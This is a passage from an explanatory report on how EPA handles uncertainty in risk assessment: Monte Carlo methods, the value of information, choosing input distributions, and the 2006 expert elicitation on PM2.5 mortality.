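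Suppose the first outer pass draws an intake of 80 milligrams and a maximum stay of 30 years. The computer then simulates 2,000 people using those values. One of them, exposed for 250 days a year over ten years, has a risk of 5.6 in a million. If the next outer pass draws 160 milligrams, a person exposed for the same length of time has a risk of 11.2 in a million. Each outer pass produces a complete risk curve for a population. EPA ran 250 passes, simulating 500,000 people in all.

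The 250 values for the 95th percentile had a median of 19 in a million, and 90% of them were between 9.1 and 31. If the level of concern were 20 in a million, a manager could put the chance of the 95th percentile exceeding it at a little under one half. EPA also made three one-dimensional runs, with low, middle and high values for both uncertain quantities, and the 95th percentile ranged from 7 to 35 in a million. This range is similar, but three runs cannot show how probable any value within it is.

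Those probabilities depend on the distributions in the outer loop. The range for soil intake came from three equally plausible studies, which gave 50, 100 and 200 milligrams a day. EPA represented them with a uniform distribution, which gives intakes above 100 a two-thirds probability, although only one study found an intake above 100. Weighting the three studies equally would have lowered the median. The interval also omits uncertainty about the concentration and the slope factor, which were fixed in both loops.

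### What is better information worth?

More analysis and sampling cost money. According to EPA, one advantage of probabilistic methods is that they can estimate the expected value of additional information, or how much that information would reduce the manager's expected loss. Calculating this requires putting a cost on each way the decision could go wrong.

In an invented example, removing contaminated soil costs $2 million. Leaving it costs nothing if the risk is acceptable, but $10 million in harm and later cleanup if it isn't. The best estimate is that the risk is acceptable, but an uncertainty analysis gives a 40% probability that it is too high.

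| What the manager knows | Best decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best estimate | Leave the soil | $4 million |
| The 40% probability | Remove the soil | $2 million |
| The result of a survey that is right 90% of the time | Remove the soil only if the survey finds a high risk | $1.24 million |
| The truth | Remove the soil only if the risk is too high | $0.8 million |

Taking uncertainty into account is worth $2 million here, because it changes the decision. The survey is worth a further $760,000, so the manager should commission it if it costs less than that. Perfect information would be worth $1.2 million, which is the most anyone should pay for any research on this question. If the probability of a high risk had been 1% instead of 40%, the manager would have left the soil in place with or without the uncertainty analysis, so the analysis would have been worth nothing.

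This gives a precise meaning to the rule that further work should be able to change the decision. But the method is hard to use. EPA acknowledges that a site may have several decision makers with several goals, and that an equation may not capture them. At the wildlife refuge, someone would have had to put prices on cancers, habitat and jobs. A manager also needs at least a rough version of an uncertainty analysis before judging whether the analysis is worth its cost.

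### When more data won't come

An input may have only a few small studies behind it, as in EPA's example of soil intake. A new study could cost too much, take too long, or fail to reduce the uncertainty. The assessor may still be able to go beyond Tier 1 by giving the input a rough triangular or uniform distribution and testing how much it affects the risk estimate. If the effect is small, the assessor can keep the rough distribution. If it is large, the assessor should tell the manager, who may decide to pay for more data.

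If nobody can reduce an important uncertainty, EPA says it may be necessary to leave the tiered process. The assessor can still present the simulation, and the uncertainty may influence which percentile the manager uses. But EPA suggests the manager may want to give more weight to the point estimate in that case.

This seems to conflict with EPA's advice on wildlife, which says that a probabilistic analysis of uncertainty may be most helpful when data are limited or absent. Both can be right, because an analysis may show how little anyone knows without being a good basis for a decision. It's less obvious why the point estimate deserves more weight, since it depends on the same missing data. But it can use EPA's cautious defaults, so a manager who gives up on the simulation still has an agreed number.

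## Where do input distributions come from when data are scarce or missing?

An assessor who lacks good measurements can choose an input distribution in several ways. The table lists them from most evidence to least, using the well as an example.

| Basis | What the assessor uses | Example for the well |
|---|---|---|
| Site data | Measurements of the people or place at risk | A survey of how much water the residents drink |
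| Surrogate data | Measurements of a similar population | A national survey of tap-water intake |
| Mechanism | Knowledge of the process that produces the values | A lognormal distribution for a concentration that many multiplied factors determine |
| Rough shape | Physical limits, perhaps with a likeliest value | A uniform distribution between the lowest and highest plausible concentrations |
| Judgment alone | An expert's opinion | A hydrologist's guess at the concentration |

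EPA's advice on choosing input distributions is in its 1997 principles and in Appendix B of its 2001 Superfund guidance, which is in the same file as Appendix A, *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001). In April 1998, 21 specialists discussed the problem at a two-day EPA workshop in New York. EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments* (1999) records their individual views, which are not agency guidance.

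### Surrogate data

A surrogate study measures a population that resembles the people at risk but does not include them. The water intake figures in the well example are surrogate data, because nobody surveyed the people who drink from that well. EPA considers surrogate data reasonable for quantities such as body weight, time spent showering and weekly working hours.

The assessor has to ask how the two populations differ and how the difference would affect the result. Sometimes the direction of the bias is obvious, as with measurements of arsenic in the air near smelters, which would overstate the average American's exposure but could still serve as a high-end estimate. When an assessor applies one state's survey to the whole country, the direction may be unknown, and EPA warns against unsupported assumptions about it. EPA also recommends collecting at least a small amount of local data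 to check whether the borrowed distribution is reasonable.

Differences in time scale are easy to miss. A survey may last a few days, while cancer risk depends on decades of exposure. Somebody who drinks three litres of water on a hot day may average one litre a day over the year, so a one-day survey overstates how much people differ in their long-run average intake.

The specialists at the workshop preferred to ask whether data were "adequate", or "useful and informative", rather than representative. Almost all data fail to represent the target population in some way, and the population changes as people move. The specialists suggested checking whether any plausible adjustment to the data would change the decision. By this standard, data can be adequate for one purpose but not another. For example, data on how much soil children swallow might support an estimate of the average but not of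 the high end.

They disagreed at first about which way to adjust imperfect data. Some wanted adjustments to err on the side of protecting health. Others replied that exaggerating one risk can draw attention and money away from another. Most came to accept that assessors should aim for accuracy and leave caution to the decision makers, who can apply it openly.

If two surrogate studies seem equally suitable, EPA recommends in Appendix B that analysts run a separate simulation with each and compare the results. It discourages them from inventing a probability for each candidate distribution and mixing the distributions in one run, which would hide the disagreement between the studies.

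### Mechanism

EPA wants assessors to justify their choice of distribution, where possible, by the process that produces the values. A quantity that is the sum of many independent influences, none of them dominant, tends to follow a bell curve. If the quantity is instead the product of many such influences, its logarithm is a sum, so the quantity tends to be lognormal. This is one reason chemical concentrations in soil and water are often roughly lognormal. When independent events occur at a constant average rate, the waiting times between them follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are most common.

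Such reasoning suggests a family of curves but not the median or spread. It can also mislead, because the argument for a lognormal distribution weakens if one factor dominates the product.

### Fitted and empirical distributions

An assessor who has measurements can use them directly or fit a curve to them. Using them directly, as an empirical distribution, means that the simulation draws at random from the recorded values, each with the same probability. This requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, but the simulation can never produce a value larger than the largest in the sample. To fit a curve, the assessor picks a family of distributions and estimates its parameters, often by maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable. A fitted curve can extend beyond the data, but how far depends on the family.

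Appendix B illustrates this with published percentiles of how many milligrams of soil young children swallow a day. EPA fitted a lognormal distribution and a beta distribution, which is flexible and has lower and upper limits.

| Percentile | Reported | Fitted beta | Fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 45 | 44 | 31 |
| 90th | 186 | 165 | 216 |
| 95th | 208 | 205 | 375 |
| 99th | 225 | about 270 | about 1,050 |

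The last two figures in the bottom row are calculated from the parameters EPA gives for its curves. EPA's table lists 322 and 3,346 there, which are the 99.9th percentiles. Even with the recalculated figures, the lognormal curve is far too high at the upper end, and EPA chose the beta. A workshop participant described fitting several distributions to soil-intake data and finding that the choice of distribution changed cleanup goals by a factor of two or three.

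### Why a test cannot pick the winner

Software can run a goodness-of-fit test on dozens of families of distributions in seconds. The test measures the gap between the data and a curve, then calculates how often a sample drawn from that curve would show a gap at least as large. If such a gap would be very rare, the analyst rejects the curve. Otherwise the curve passes, but so may several others that give different probabilities for extreme values.

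The result of a goodness-of-fit test depends heavily on sample size. Almost any curve passes when data are few, while a test on thousands of measurements may reject a good curve because of differences too small to matter. Two tests can also rank the same curves differently because they emphasise different parts of the distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive near the median, while the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails. One specialist at the workshop worried that a strict testing requirement would discourage companies from collecting data, since a small sample makes it easy to pass.

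Christopher Frey, who chaired the workshop, showed how uncertain a distribution fitted to a small sample can be. He fitted a normal and a lognormal distribution to nine measurements of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. To see how uncertain the lognormal fit was, he drew 2,000 artificial samples of nine from the fitted curve and refitted the distribution to each. The results varied widely in the upper tail. The same exercise with the normal distribution gave a narrower range there, but that apparent certainty came from the choice of distribution. The normal distribution could be rejected on physical grounds because it also predicted negative concentrations, which are impossible.

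The specialists unanimously preferred to plot the data against the fitted curve. On a probability plot, a perfect fit is a straight line, and a viewer can see whether the fit is poor in the part of the curve that matters for the decision. Lawrence Myers attended as an observer from the Research Triangle Institute, a contractor that had fitted distributions for EPA. He said he would rather defend a quantitative model in court than a graph. A specialist answered that people in an adversarial case might go on a "fishing expedition" for a test that gave the result they wanted. People can also read a plot to suit their own case, but the other side can at least see where the curve fits poorly.

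### Rough shapes

When there are no data worth fitting, an assessor can set limits from physical reasoning and choose a simple shape. A uniform distribution makes every value between the limits equally likely. A triangular distribution has a most likely value, and its density falls linearly from there to zero at each limit. Log-uniform and log-triangular distributions have these shapes on a logarithmic scale. For example, a log-uniform distribution from 0.001 to 0.1 gives the ranges 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1 equal probability.

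EPA accepts rough distribution shapes for screening. It argues that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on the shapes of their distributions, but it acknowledges "some controversy" about using rough shapes without data.

The main defence is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

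where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy is 0.94. As Vose Software's *Maximum entropy formalism* explains, the method selects the distribution of greatest uncertainty that is consistent with the available information. If an analyst knows only the limits, the answer is the uniform distribution. A known mean and standard deviation lead to the normal distribution, and a positive quantity with a known average leads to the exponential. Appendix B draws partly on this idea in its table of preliminary distributions, with the warning that the result is only as credible as the information behind it.

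Critics object that an analyst who uses a triangular distribution claims to know a lower limit, an upper limit and a most likely value that nobody has measured. The distribution also gives values outside the limits a probability of zero. Maximum entropy doesn't justify the triangle either. A curve that peaks at the stated value and is almost flat elsewhere between the limits has higher entropy, so the triangle's steep, straight sides add information that the expert never gave.

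Vose Software's *Distributions used in modeling expert opinion* reports that, in the company's experience, experts who can name a minimum and a maximum almost always have an opinion about the most likely value too, so a uniform distribution ignores part of what they think. This is a good argument for using a triangular distribution when the expert has some basis for that opinion. But if nobody has observed the quantity, the most likely value may be no better founded than the minimum and maximum.

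### A concentration known only within a factor of 100

Suppose nobody has tested the well properly, and the concentration is known only to be between 0.001 and 0.1 milligrams per litre. Every other input stays at its point estimate, so the risk is proportional to the concentration, and it is 12 in a million at 0.01 mg/L.

| Assumption | Mean concentration (mg/L) | Mean risk per million | Probability that the risk exceeds 10 in a million |
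|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.051 | 59 | 92% |
| Triangular, peak at 0.01 | 0.037 | 43 | 94% |
| Log-uniform | 0.021 | 25 | 53% |
| Log-triangular, peak at 0.01 on the log scale | 0.015 | 18 | 57% |
| Uniform in litres per milligram | 0.0047 | 5.5 | 11% |

The mean of the uniform distribution is the midpoint of the range, about 0.05. The mean of the log-uniform distribution is the width of the range divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the limits, or 0.099 / ln(100), which is about 0.02. The uniform mean is higher because that distribution puts 91% of the probability above 0.01, compared with 50% for the log-uniform.

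The last row describes the same limits in different units. A concentration between 0.001 and 0.1 milligrams per litre means that one milligram of the chemical is spread through 10 to 1,000 litres of water. An analyst who treats every number of litres in that range as equally likely gets a mean concentration less than a tenth of the mean from a uniform distribution over concentration. Each of the three "ignorant" assumptions (uniform, log-uniform and uniform in litres) spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. Maximum entropy cannot determine which quantity to use, because for a continuous quantity the answer depends on the scale the analyst starts from.

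Errors of this kind compound. If a model multiplies four independent inputs, each with these limits, the mean of the product is about 30 times higher with uniform distributions than with log-uniform ones.

A logarithmic scale is usually the more natural choice when the limits are orders of magnitude apart. A uniform distribution from 0.001 to 0.1 on an ordinary scale makes a value above 0.01 ten times as likely as one below it, and few people who are unsure where the value lies in that range believe that. But here the logarithmic scale also gives a lower risk, so it is the less cautious choice. Some specialists would avoid choosing a shape and use probability boxes, pairs of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the evidence.

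### The widest family

EPA's third principle is that when data on an important input are limited, the assessor should use the "widest distributional family consistent with the state of knowledge". A narrow distribution would imply that someone had ruled out the values it excludes. The assessor should also test whether the findings change with the shape of the distribution.

EPA does not define "widest", which is a problem for the well because the uniform and log-uniform distributions cover the same range, and which of them looks wider depends on the scale. EPA also warns in the same document against unreasonably large ranges as well as overly restrictive ones. The test of shape is therefore the more useful part of the advice. If the level of concern at the well were 100 in a million, the probability of exceeding it would be 15% with the uniform distribution, 3% with the log-uniform and 0.2%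 with the uniform in litres. A manager might well make the same decision in all three cases. If the level of concern were 10 in a million, the shape could determine the decision, and the assessor would have to report that.

Appendix B cites experiments in which the shapes of the input distributions had little effect on the high percentiles of risk, as long as each input kept the same mean and variance. This is reassuring when an assessor has enough data to estimate the mean and variance. Without data, the choice of shape also sets the mean and variance, as the table shows.

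### Judgment and updating

If an assessor cannot set even limits by physical reasoning, only judgment is left. A participant in the 1998 workshop described a case where judgment failed. Assessors had relied on a facility's operators to predict its releases of a contaminant, and the operators did not foresee surges that turned out to make up 20 to 30% of the distribution. Formal elicitation is meant to reduce such errors by structuring the questions experts are asked.

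Expert judgment is easier to defend when it serves as a starting point that measurements can correct. In Bayesian analysis, this starting distribution is called the prior. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of seeing the new data if that value were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The result is called the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next batch of data.

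A few measurements can do much to settle a disagreement about the shape of a distribution. Suppose about two thirds of water samples from the well give a reading within a factor of two of the true average, with lognormal errors. The table shows the mean concentration after one reading of 0.02 mg/L and after four readings centred on that value.

| Prior | No samples | One sample | Four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
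| Uniform | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Log-uniform | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Uniform in litres per milligram | 0.0047 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

Before sampling, the highest mean is eleven times the lowest. One sample reduces the ratio to 2.3, and four reduce it to 1.3. At that point, another sample would matter more than further debate about the prior.

Updating has two limitations. First, all of these priors give zero probability to concentrations above 0.1 mg/L, so if the true concentration were 0.3 mg/L, no number of samples could move the estimate past 0.1. This is a strong reason to set wide bounds or use a distribution without bounds. Second, updating requires data that depend on the unknown quantity in a known way, which here means knowing how accurate the water samples are.

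Analysts can also use Bayesian methods to adapt surrogate data. A workshop participant presented a model that related arsenic concentrations in US public water supplies to other characteristics of the supplies. An analyst who knew those characteristics for a particular group of supplies could use the national data to estimate the group's arsenic levels.

### Borrowing from similar hazards

The boldest use of surrogates is to borrow a distribution from a different kind of hazard. One specialist at the workshop said that beyond the range of the data "we know nothing". Another disagreed and suggested that similar situations with more data could guide extrapolation.

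Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes this for AI systems whose failures nobody has yet recorded in sufficient numbers. The example is an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. For an AI-driven picking robot, the analyst starts with the distribution of picking times for older automated machinery. Since AI may also fail in new ways, the analyst then adds a small probability ε of a time from a second distribution with a much heavier tail:

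F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_old(t) + ε F_extreme(t)

Each F(t) is the probability that the time is no longer than t. Perrier also describes a simpler version. The analyst assumes that the AI behaves exactly like the system it replaces, refits the curve as records accumulate, and uses a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the distribution family still fits. Early on, when records are few, the test would have little power to detect a poor fit.

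Perrier simulated the business with two different models of how the stages affect each other. The first links the distributions of the three stages through correlations. In this model, replacing every stage with AI lowered the 95th percentile of the total cost or delay from 43 to 31, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In the second model, the business moves between states such as normal operation and major failure, and the same replacement raised the 95th percentile from 91 to 167. The two scales are not comparable, but the 95th percentile moved in opposite directions. Perrier assumed all the parameters, so the results illustrate a method and are not evidence about real AI systems.

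The forecasting stage also contains a mistake. Perrier gives the AI forecaster a 2% chance of an "extreme" error, drawn from a distribution with a mean of about 3.7, but its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The "extreme" errors are therefore usually smaller than the ordinary ones, which would have been clear from a plot.

More generally, the borrowed data describe only the old machinery's failures. The probability and size of new, extreme failures still come from expert judgment, as Perrier acknowledges. If those failures account for most of the risk, the borrowed data contribute little to the estimate, although the mixture may appear to be based on data.

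EPA's questions about surrogate data are a reasonable test of such an analogy. The same kind of process should cause failures in both systems, and an analyst should be able to say which differences would make the new system more or less dangerous. Independent breakdowns of old machines, for instance, are a poor guide to a fault in software that every robot shares. The unit of exposure must also match, because a failure rate per hour of operation can't be converted to a rate per year without knowing how many hours the system will run. If several analogies seem plausible, the analyst should run each one separately and show how much the results differ.

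Some data from the new system itself would be the most convincing support for a borrowed distribution. A warehouse operator could begin checking one within weeks, because its robots pick goods every day. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an analyst can check predictions about smaller failures or warning signs, but estimating the catastrophe's probability from these requires a further assumption about how they relate to it.

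## How has EPA used expert judgment in place of data?

EPA's Principle 6 calls for assessors to be explicit about expert judgment but doesn't specify how to obtain it. One way is expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists state their beliefs about a quantity as probabilities. EPA's most thorough use of it concerned fine particulate matter (PM2.5), airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Twelve experts estimated how much a reduction in these particles would lower the death rate.

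Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95% of the dollar benefits in several of EPA's major clean-air analyses. EPA based its estimates of avoided deaths on cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cities with cleaner and dirtier air. The two most important were the American Cancer Society (ACS) study of about 500,000 adults and the Harvard Six Cities study of about 8,000. Each reports a confidence interval, but that interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility that something else about the dirtier cities raises the death rate. According to EPA, a National Academies panel pointed out this gap in 2002 and suggested using expert judgment to fill it.

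The experts therefore had a great deal of evidence to interpret. They had to judge how far to trust the studies and in which direction the results might be wrong. Their question also concerned dose-response, which the eight conditions for human health assessments in EPA's 1997 policy did not cover.

### The pilot

EPA's *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004) reports a trial with five experts, which the consultancy Industrial Economics ran with staff from EPA and the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Each expert estimated how much annual deaths would change if long-term average PM2.5 changed by 1 microgram per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Their median estimates ranged from about zero to 0.7%, and four of the five were at or below 0.5%. Two experts were around 90% sure that long-term exposure causes deaths, and the other three put the probability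 at 40 to 50%.

The consultants averaged the five distributions with equal weights, which gave a mean of 0.33%. The combined distribution had nearly three times the variance of a pooled estimate from the two cohort studies, so the experts had allowed for more than sampling error.

The pilot also had several weaknesses. Its separate questions about long-term and short-term exposure made the interviews feel rushed. The experts never met to discuss the evidence. Peer reviewers worried that experts would stay too close to one published figure, and several disliked the combined distribution. The consultants changed all of this in the full study.

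### Defining the quantity

EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the full study, which Roman, Walker and colleagues published in a journal as *Expert judgment assessment of the mortality impact* (2008). The main question was by what percentage annual deaths from all causes among US adults would fall if average PM2.5 fell permanently by 1 µg/m³ across the country. With about 2.4 million deaths a year, an answer of 1% means about 24,000 fewer deaths annually.

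Such a question passes the clairvoyance test, a common check, if somebody who knew everything could answer it without asking for more information. "How dangerous is soot?" fails the test. The team spent 16 months on the wording and the interview plan. It consulted more than 30 scientists at a symposium and rehearsed the whole interview with two EPA researchers. It also set some background assumptions, such as no change in the nation's housing.

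The team could ask the experts for the final quantity directly or for the parts of a model that would produce it. To estimate how many newspapers Americans buy, for instance, one can ask for the total, or for the population of each state and the share who read a paper. The second approach is more transparent, but the experts have to agree on the model first. The team thought twelve experts were unlikely to agree, and studies comparing the approaches had given mixed results. It therefore asked detailed questions about the evidence and then asked for the final quantity directly.

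### Choosing and preparing the experts

To limit their own influence over the panel, the consultants asked scientists to nominate one another. They counted publications on the health effects of particles, picked the 32 most prolific authors, and asked each for ten names. They divided these nominators into four groups with different criteria, such as knowledge of biological mechanisms or experience with policy. The nine experts chosen were the top two names from each group and the next most popular name overall.

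Most of the nine were epidemiologists, so EPA got another list from the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation, and the consultants recruited three more people from it. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one medical researcher. Eight other candidates declined, mostly because of the time required.

The panel included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, lead authors on the Six Cities and ACS studies. Leaving out the people who knew the evidence best would have been odd, but including them meant that some experts were judging their own work. The report identifies the experts' answers only by letter, so a reader can't tell whether Dockery and Pope rated their studies more highly than the other experts did.

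Each expert received a binder with the questions, background statistics and more than 150 papers. At a workshop in January 2006, the team explained that people estimating probabilities give too much weight to whatever evidence comes to mind most easily. They also start from a familiar number and adjust it too little, which is called anchoring. Both habits can cause overconfidence, where a person's 90% intervals contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. The experts practised giving probabilities and then debated the evidence on particles. Eight attended the whole day, one joined part of it by telephone, and three missed it.

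### The interviews

Each interview lasted about eight hours and had two interviewers, one who specialised in elicitation and one who specialised in exposure to particles. They spent about half the time on the evidence, including possible errors in each study and the probability that the link was causal. Experts wrote potential sources of bias on cards and ranked them. When an expert took a position, the interviewers asked what evidence would support the opposite position.

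The plan was then to ask the experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by the 5th and 95th percentiles, the 25th and 75th, and finally the median. Starting at the extremes makes it harder to anchor on a published estimate. Some experts found this order unnatural and began with the median. Others preferred to give two or three values and let software fit a curve. One chose three studies, weighted them equally and combined their results by Monte Carlo simulation.

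Each expert could see their distribution on a screen, next to those from published studies. The software also converted it into deaths per year and compared these with deaths from smoking and other causes. An expert who thought the number of deaths absurd could go back and change their percentiles.

In June the experts met again and saw everyone's answers without names. The organisers did not seek a consensus, but they let experts revise their answers privately if they explained why. Four revised their answers, but only one changed his percentiles.

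### Twelve answers

The table gives each expert's estimate of the percentage fall in deaths per 1 µg/m³. Four experts gave separate answers for cleaner and dirtier air, and the table shows those for dirtier air.

| Expert | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability that the link is causal | Causal doubt already in the percentiles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 95% | Yes |
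| B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 98% | No |
| C | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| D | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 95% | No |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 99% | No |
| F | 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 100% | Yes |
| G | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 70% | No |
| H | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 90% | Yes |
| I | 0.38 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 95% | No |
| J | 0.15 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| K | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 35% | No |
| L | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 99% | No |

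The central estimates were 0.6% in the ACS study and 1.3% in the Six Cities study. Ten of the twelve experts' medians lie between them, and those of Experts A and E are higher. The experts differed more in how sure they were. Expert A's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is more than four times as wide as Expert G's. Expert G doubted more than most that particles cause deaths, but gave the narrowest range for the size of the effect if they do.

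Many experts thought the ACS figure was too low. First, the ACS volunteers were unusually well educated: only 11% had not finished high school, compared with 30% of American adults in 1980. Pollution appeared to do more harm to people with less education, and Pope showed the workshop a calculation that corrected for this and raised the ACS estimate by 30 to 50%. Second, the study often used one set of monitors for a whole metropolitan area, and such crude measurement tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. A reanalysis of the Los Angeles volunteers with finer pollution estimates found an effect two to three times as large.

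During the interviews, preliminary results also came in from a similar analysis in New York, and they didn't generally support the Los Angeles finding. At the June meeting most experts considered them too new to carry much weight, and nobody changed an estimate because of them. Several experts used Pope's calculation, which had also been unpublished when he presented it, but he had shown them his numbers, while the New York researchers had released few details. Some experts still worried that admitting new studies case by case could bias the results, and the team agreed that elicitations need a cut-off date.

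In almost every case, an expert's range was wider than the confidence interval of any one study. EPA took this as a sign that the process had worked. The wider ranges do show that the experts considered more sources of error, but not that the ranges were wide enough, because nobody knows the true effect.

The twelve experts relied on many of the same studies, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. An undetected flaw in the ACS data would mislead most of them in the same way. The consultants acknowledged that the judgments were probably not independent and concluded that more experts would have added little.

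Most medians were about twice as high as in the pilot, and confidence in a causal link had risen sharply. The consultants attributed this mainly to new research. Deaths had fallen where the air became cleaner, and a long-term experiment on mice had suggested a mechanism. But the panel was also different, so one can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the choice of experts.

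### The trouble with "causal"

Expert K's 35% lowers his average effect from 0.7% to about 0.25%, or about 6,000 deaths a year for each microgram, because a simulation uses his distribution in 35% of the draws and zero in the rest. The same calculation gives about 48,000 deaths for Expert E. The two experts' average estimates therefore differ by a factor of eight, although their medians differ by a factor of three.

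This part of the study caused the most argument. The experts could either include their doubts about causation in their percentiles or give percentiles that assumed a causal link and state the doubt separately. At the June meeting, one expert said it was hard to put the doubt completely out of mind, so combining the percentiles with the separately stated doubt might count it twice. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of a causal link and has already included a 10% probability of zero effect in the percentiles. Multiplying the remaining 90% by 90% raises the probability of zero effect to 19%. Expert A reclassified his answer for this reason, and the consultants left the combined distributions out of the report.

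Expert E had first said 95%, perhaps because it is a conventional level of scientific confidence. At the June meeting another expert pointed out that the remaining 5% was the probability that particles have no effect at all. Without changing his view of the evidence, E then raised his answer to 99%, which reduced his probability of no effect from 5% to 1%.

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarises the comments of six outside reviewers. All six praised the study, and several called it a model for the rest of the agency. But they disagreed about how to handle the causality question. David Stieb wanted the two judgments kept apart, while John Evans preferred a single answer. Granger Morgan, a leading researcher on elicitation, wasn't sure the experts had understood the option of combining them.

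Two reviewers wanted a sceptic on the panel. Their request is hard to dismiss, because one panel member, K, accounted for most of the panel's doubt about causation. One of the reviewers, Douglas Crawford-Brown, added that choosing experts by their publications may have excluded people without articles in standard journals. He also thought that subjective judgment should not be the only basis for describing uncertainty.

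### Whether to combine the answers

A regulator with distributions from twelve experts may want to combine them into one. The simplest method is to average them with equal weights, as the pilot did, but the result can be a view that none of the experts holds. An equal mixture of E's and K's distributions has a mean of about 1.1%, which is near the 8th percentile of E's distribution and the 95th of K's. It also gives a 33% probability to no effect, while E gives 1% and K gives 65%.

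Equal weighting also makes the average depend on who was chosen for the panel. The consultants had picked experts to cover the range of respected opinion, not to reflect how common each opinion was. If they had recruited three more people who agreed with K, the average would have fallen without any new finding about particles.

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance. In his method, each expert also gives percentiles for a set of questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck. A second score, for information, rewards narrow distributions.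 The weight is

weight = calibration score × information score

and an expert whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

In an invented example with ten questions, all the true answers fall inside the first expert's 90% intervals, half on each side of the median. A standard chi-squared approximation gives this expert a calibration score of 0.55. The second expert's intervals miss five of the ten answers, two below and three above, for a score of 0.014. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets about 95% of the total weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so narrow intervals can't make up for missing too many answers.

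The 2004 pilot report urged EPA to look into questions of this kind. The team for the full study decided against them because it doubted it could find questions equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. A more basic problem is that someone who is good at predicting pollution readings may not be good at judging whether pollution kills.

In 2006 there was little evidence on which method worked best. EPA notes that most comparisons had used almanac questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and had found little difference between methods. Cooke and his colleagues have since tested his method on dozens of professional studies. They scored experts on some of the questions with known answers, then used those scores to weight the experts' predictions for the rest. Performance weights usually beat equal weights on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness, mainly because they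 produced narrower distributions. Equal weights were generally at least as well calibrated. These tests all use quantities that somebody could eventually measure.

The third option is to keep the experts' answers separate. Morgan and others had long preferred this when experts disagree about the underlying science. As with rival surrogate studies, an analyst can run the model once for each expert and see whether the decision changes. EPA's scientific advisers also told the agency to present every individual judgment and look into the reasons for disagreement before considering whether to combine them. The 2006 report therefore gives twelve separate distributions and pools them only for sensitivity tests. Some of these tested features of the study's design, such as the workshops, and one tested each expert's influence. Removing Expert E lowered the pooled mean by 8%, removing Expert K raised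 it by 8%, and removing anyone else changed it less.

Reporting each expert's answer separately seems right for this panel, because an official who sees K's answer can ask why it differs and judge the reasons. But the official then has to weight the answers, perhaps without explaining how.

### Use in regulation

EPA used the experts' judgments alongside the cohort studies, never in place of them. It used the pilot's results in its uncertainty analyses for a 2004 rule on off-road diesel engines and two 2005 rules on power plants and other large sources. After the full study, it calculated the benefits of new particulate standards using each of the twelve experts' judgments separately, and showed the results next to those based on the cohort studies.

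In June 2010, EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* listed the elicitation alongside newer research on whether there is a level of PM2.5 below which nobody's risk of death rises. Eleven of the twelve experts had not included such a threshold in their estimates, and the twelfth, K, had thought one 50% likely. By 2012, when EPA tightened the annual standard, its main benefit estimates came from updated versions of the ACS and Six Cities studies. The elicitation results had become supplementary, probably in part because the experts had interpreted the evidence as it stood in early 2006. A new elicitation would again have taken a lot of time from EPA and the experts.

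An EPA task force published a white paper on elicitation in 2011, after a review by the agency's Science Advisory Board. The paper discussed good practice and when the method is worth using. It did not set conditions for acceptance like those EPA had set for Monte Carlo analysis.

### EPA's decision in 2026

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. It announced the change in documents accompanying a rule on new gas turbines, released on 12 January, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The final rule gave no dollar figure for health benefits, although EPA's 2024 proposal had estimated them at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

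EPA cited uncertainty as its reason, writing that its past practice had often given the public a "false sense of precision" about these benefits and that the effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* quotes EPA's plan to keep quantifying emissions but leave out the dollar values until it is confident enough in the modelling. An EPA spokesperson told Axios that not monetizing the health impact does not mean ignoring it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

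The National Academies panel had similarly complained in 2002 that the published intervals left out important uncertainties. EPA responded then by asking experts for wider ranges, but in 2026 it responded by removing the estimate.

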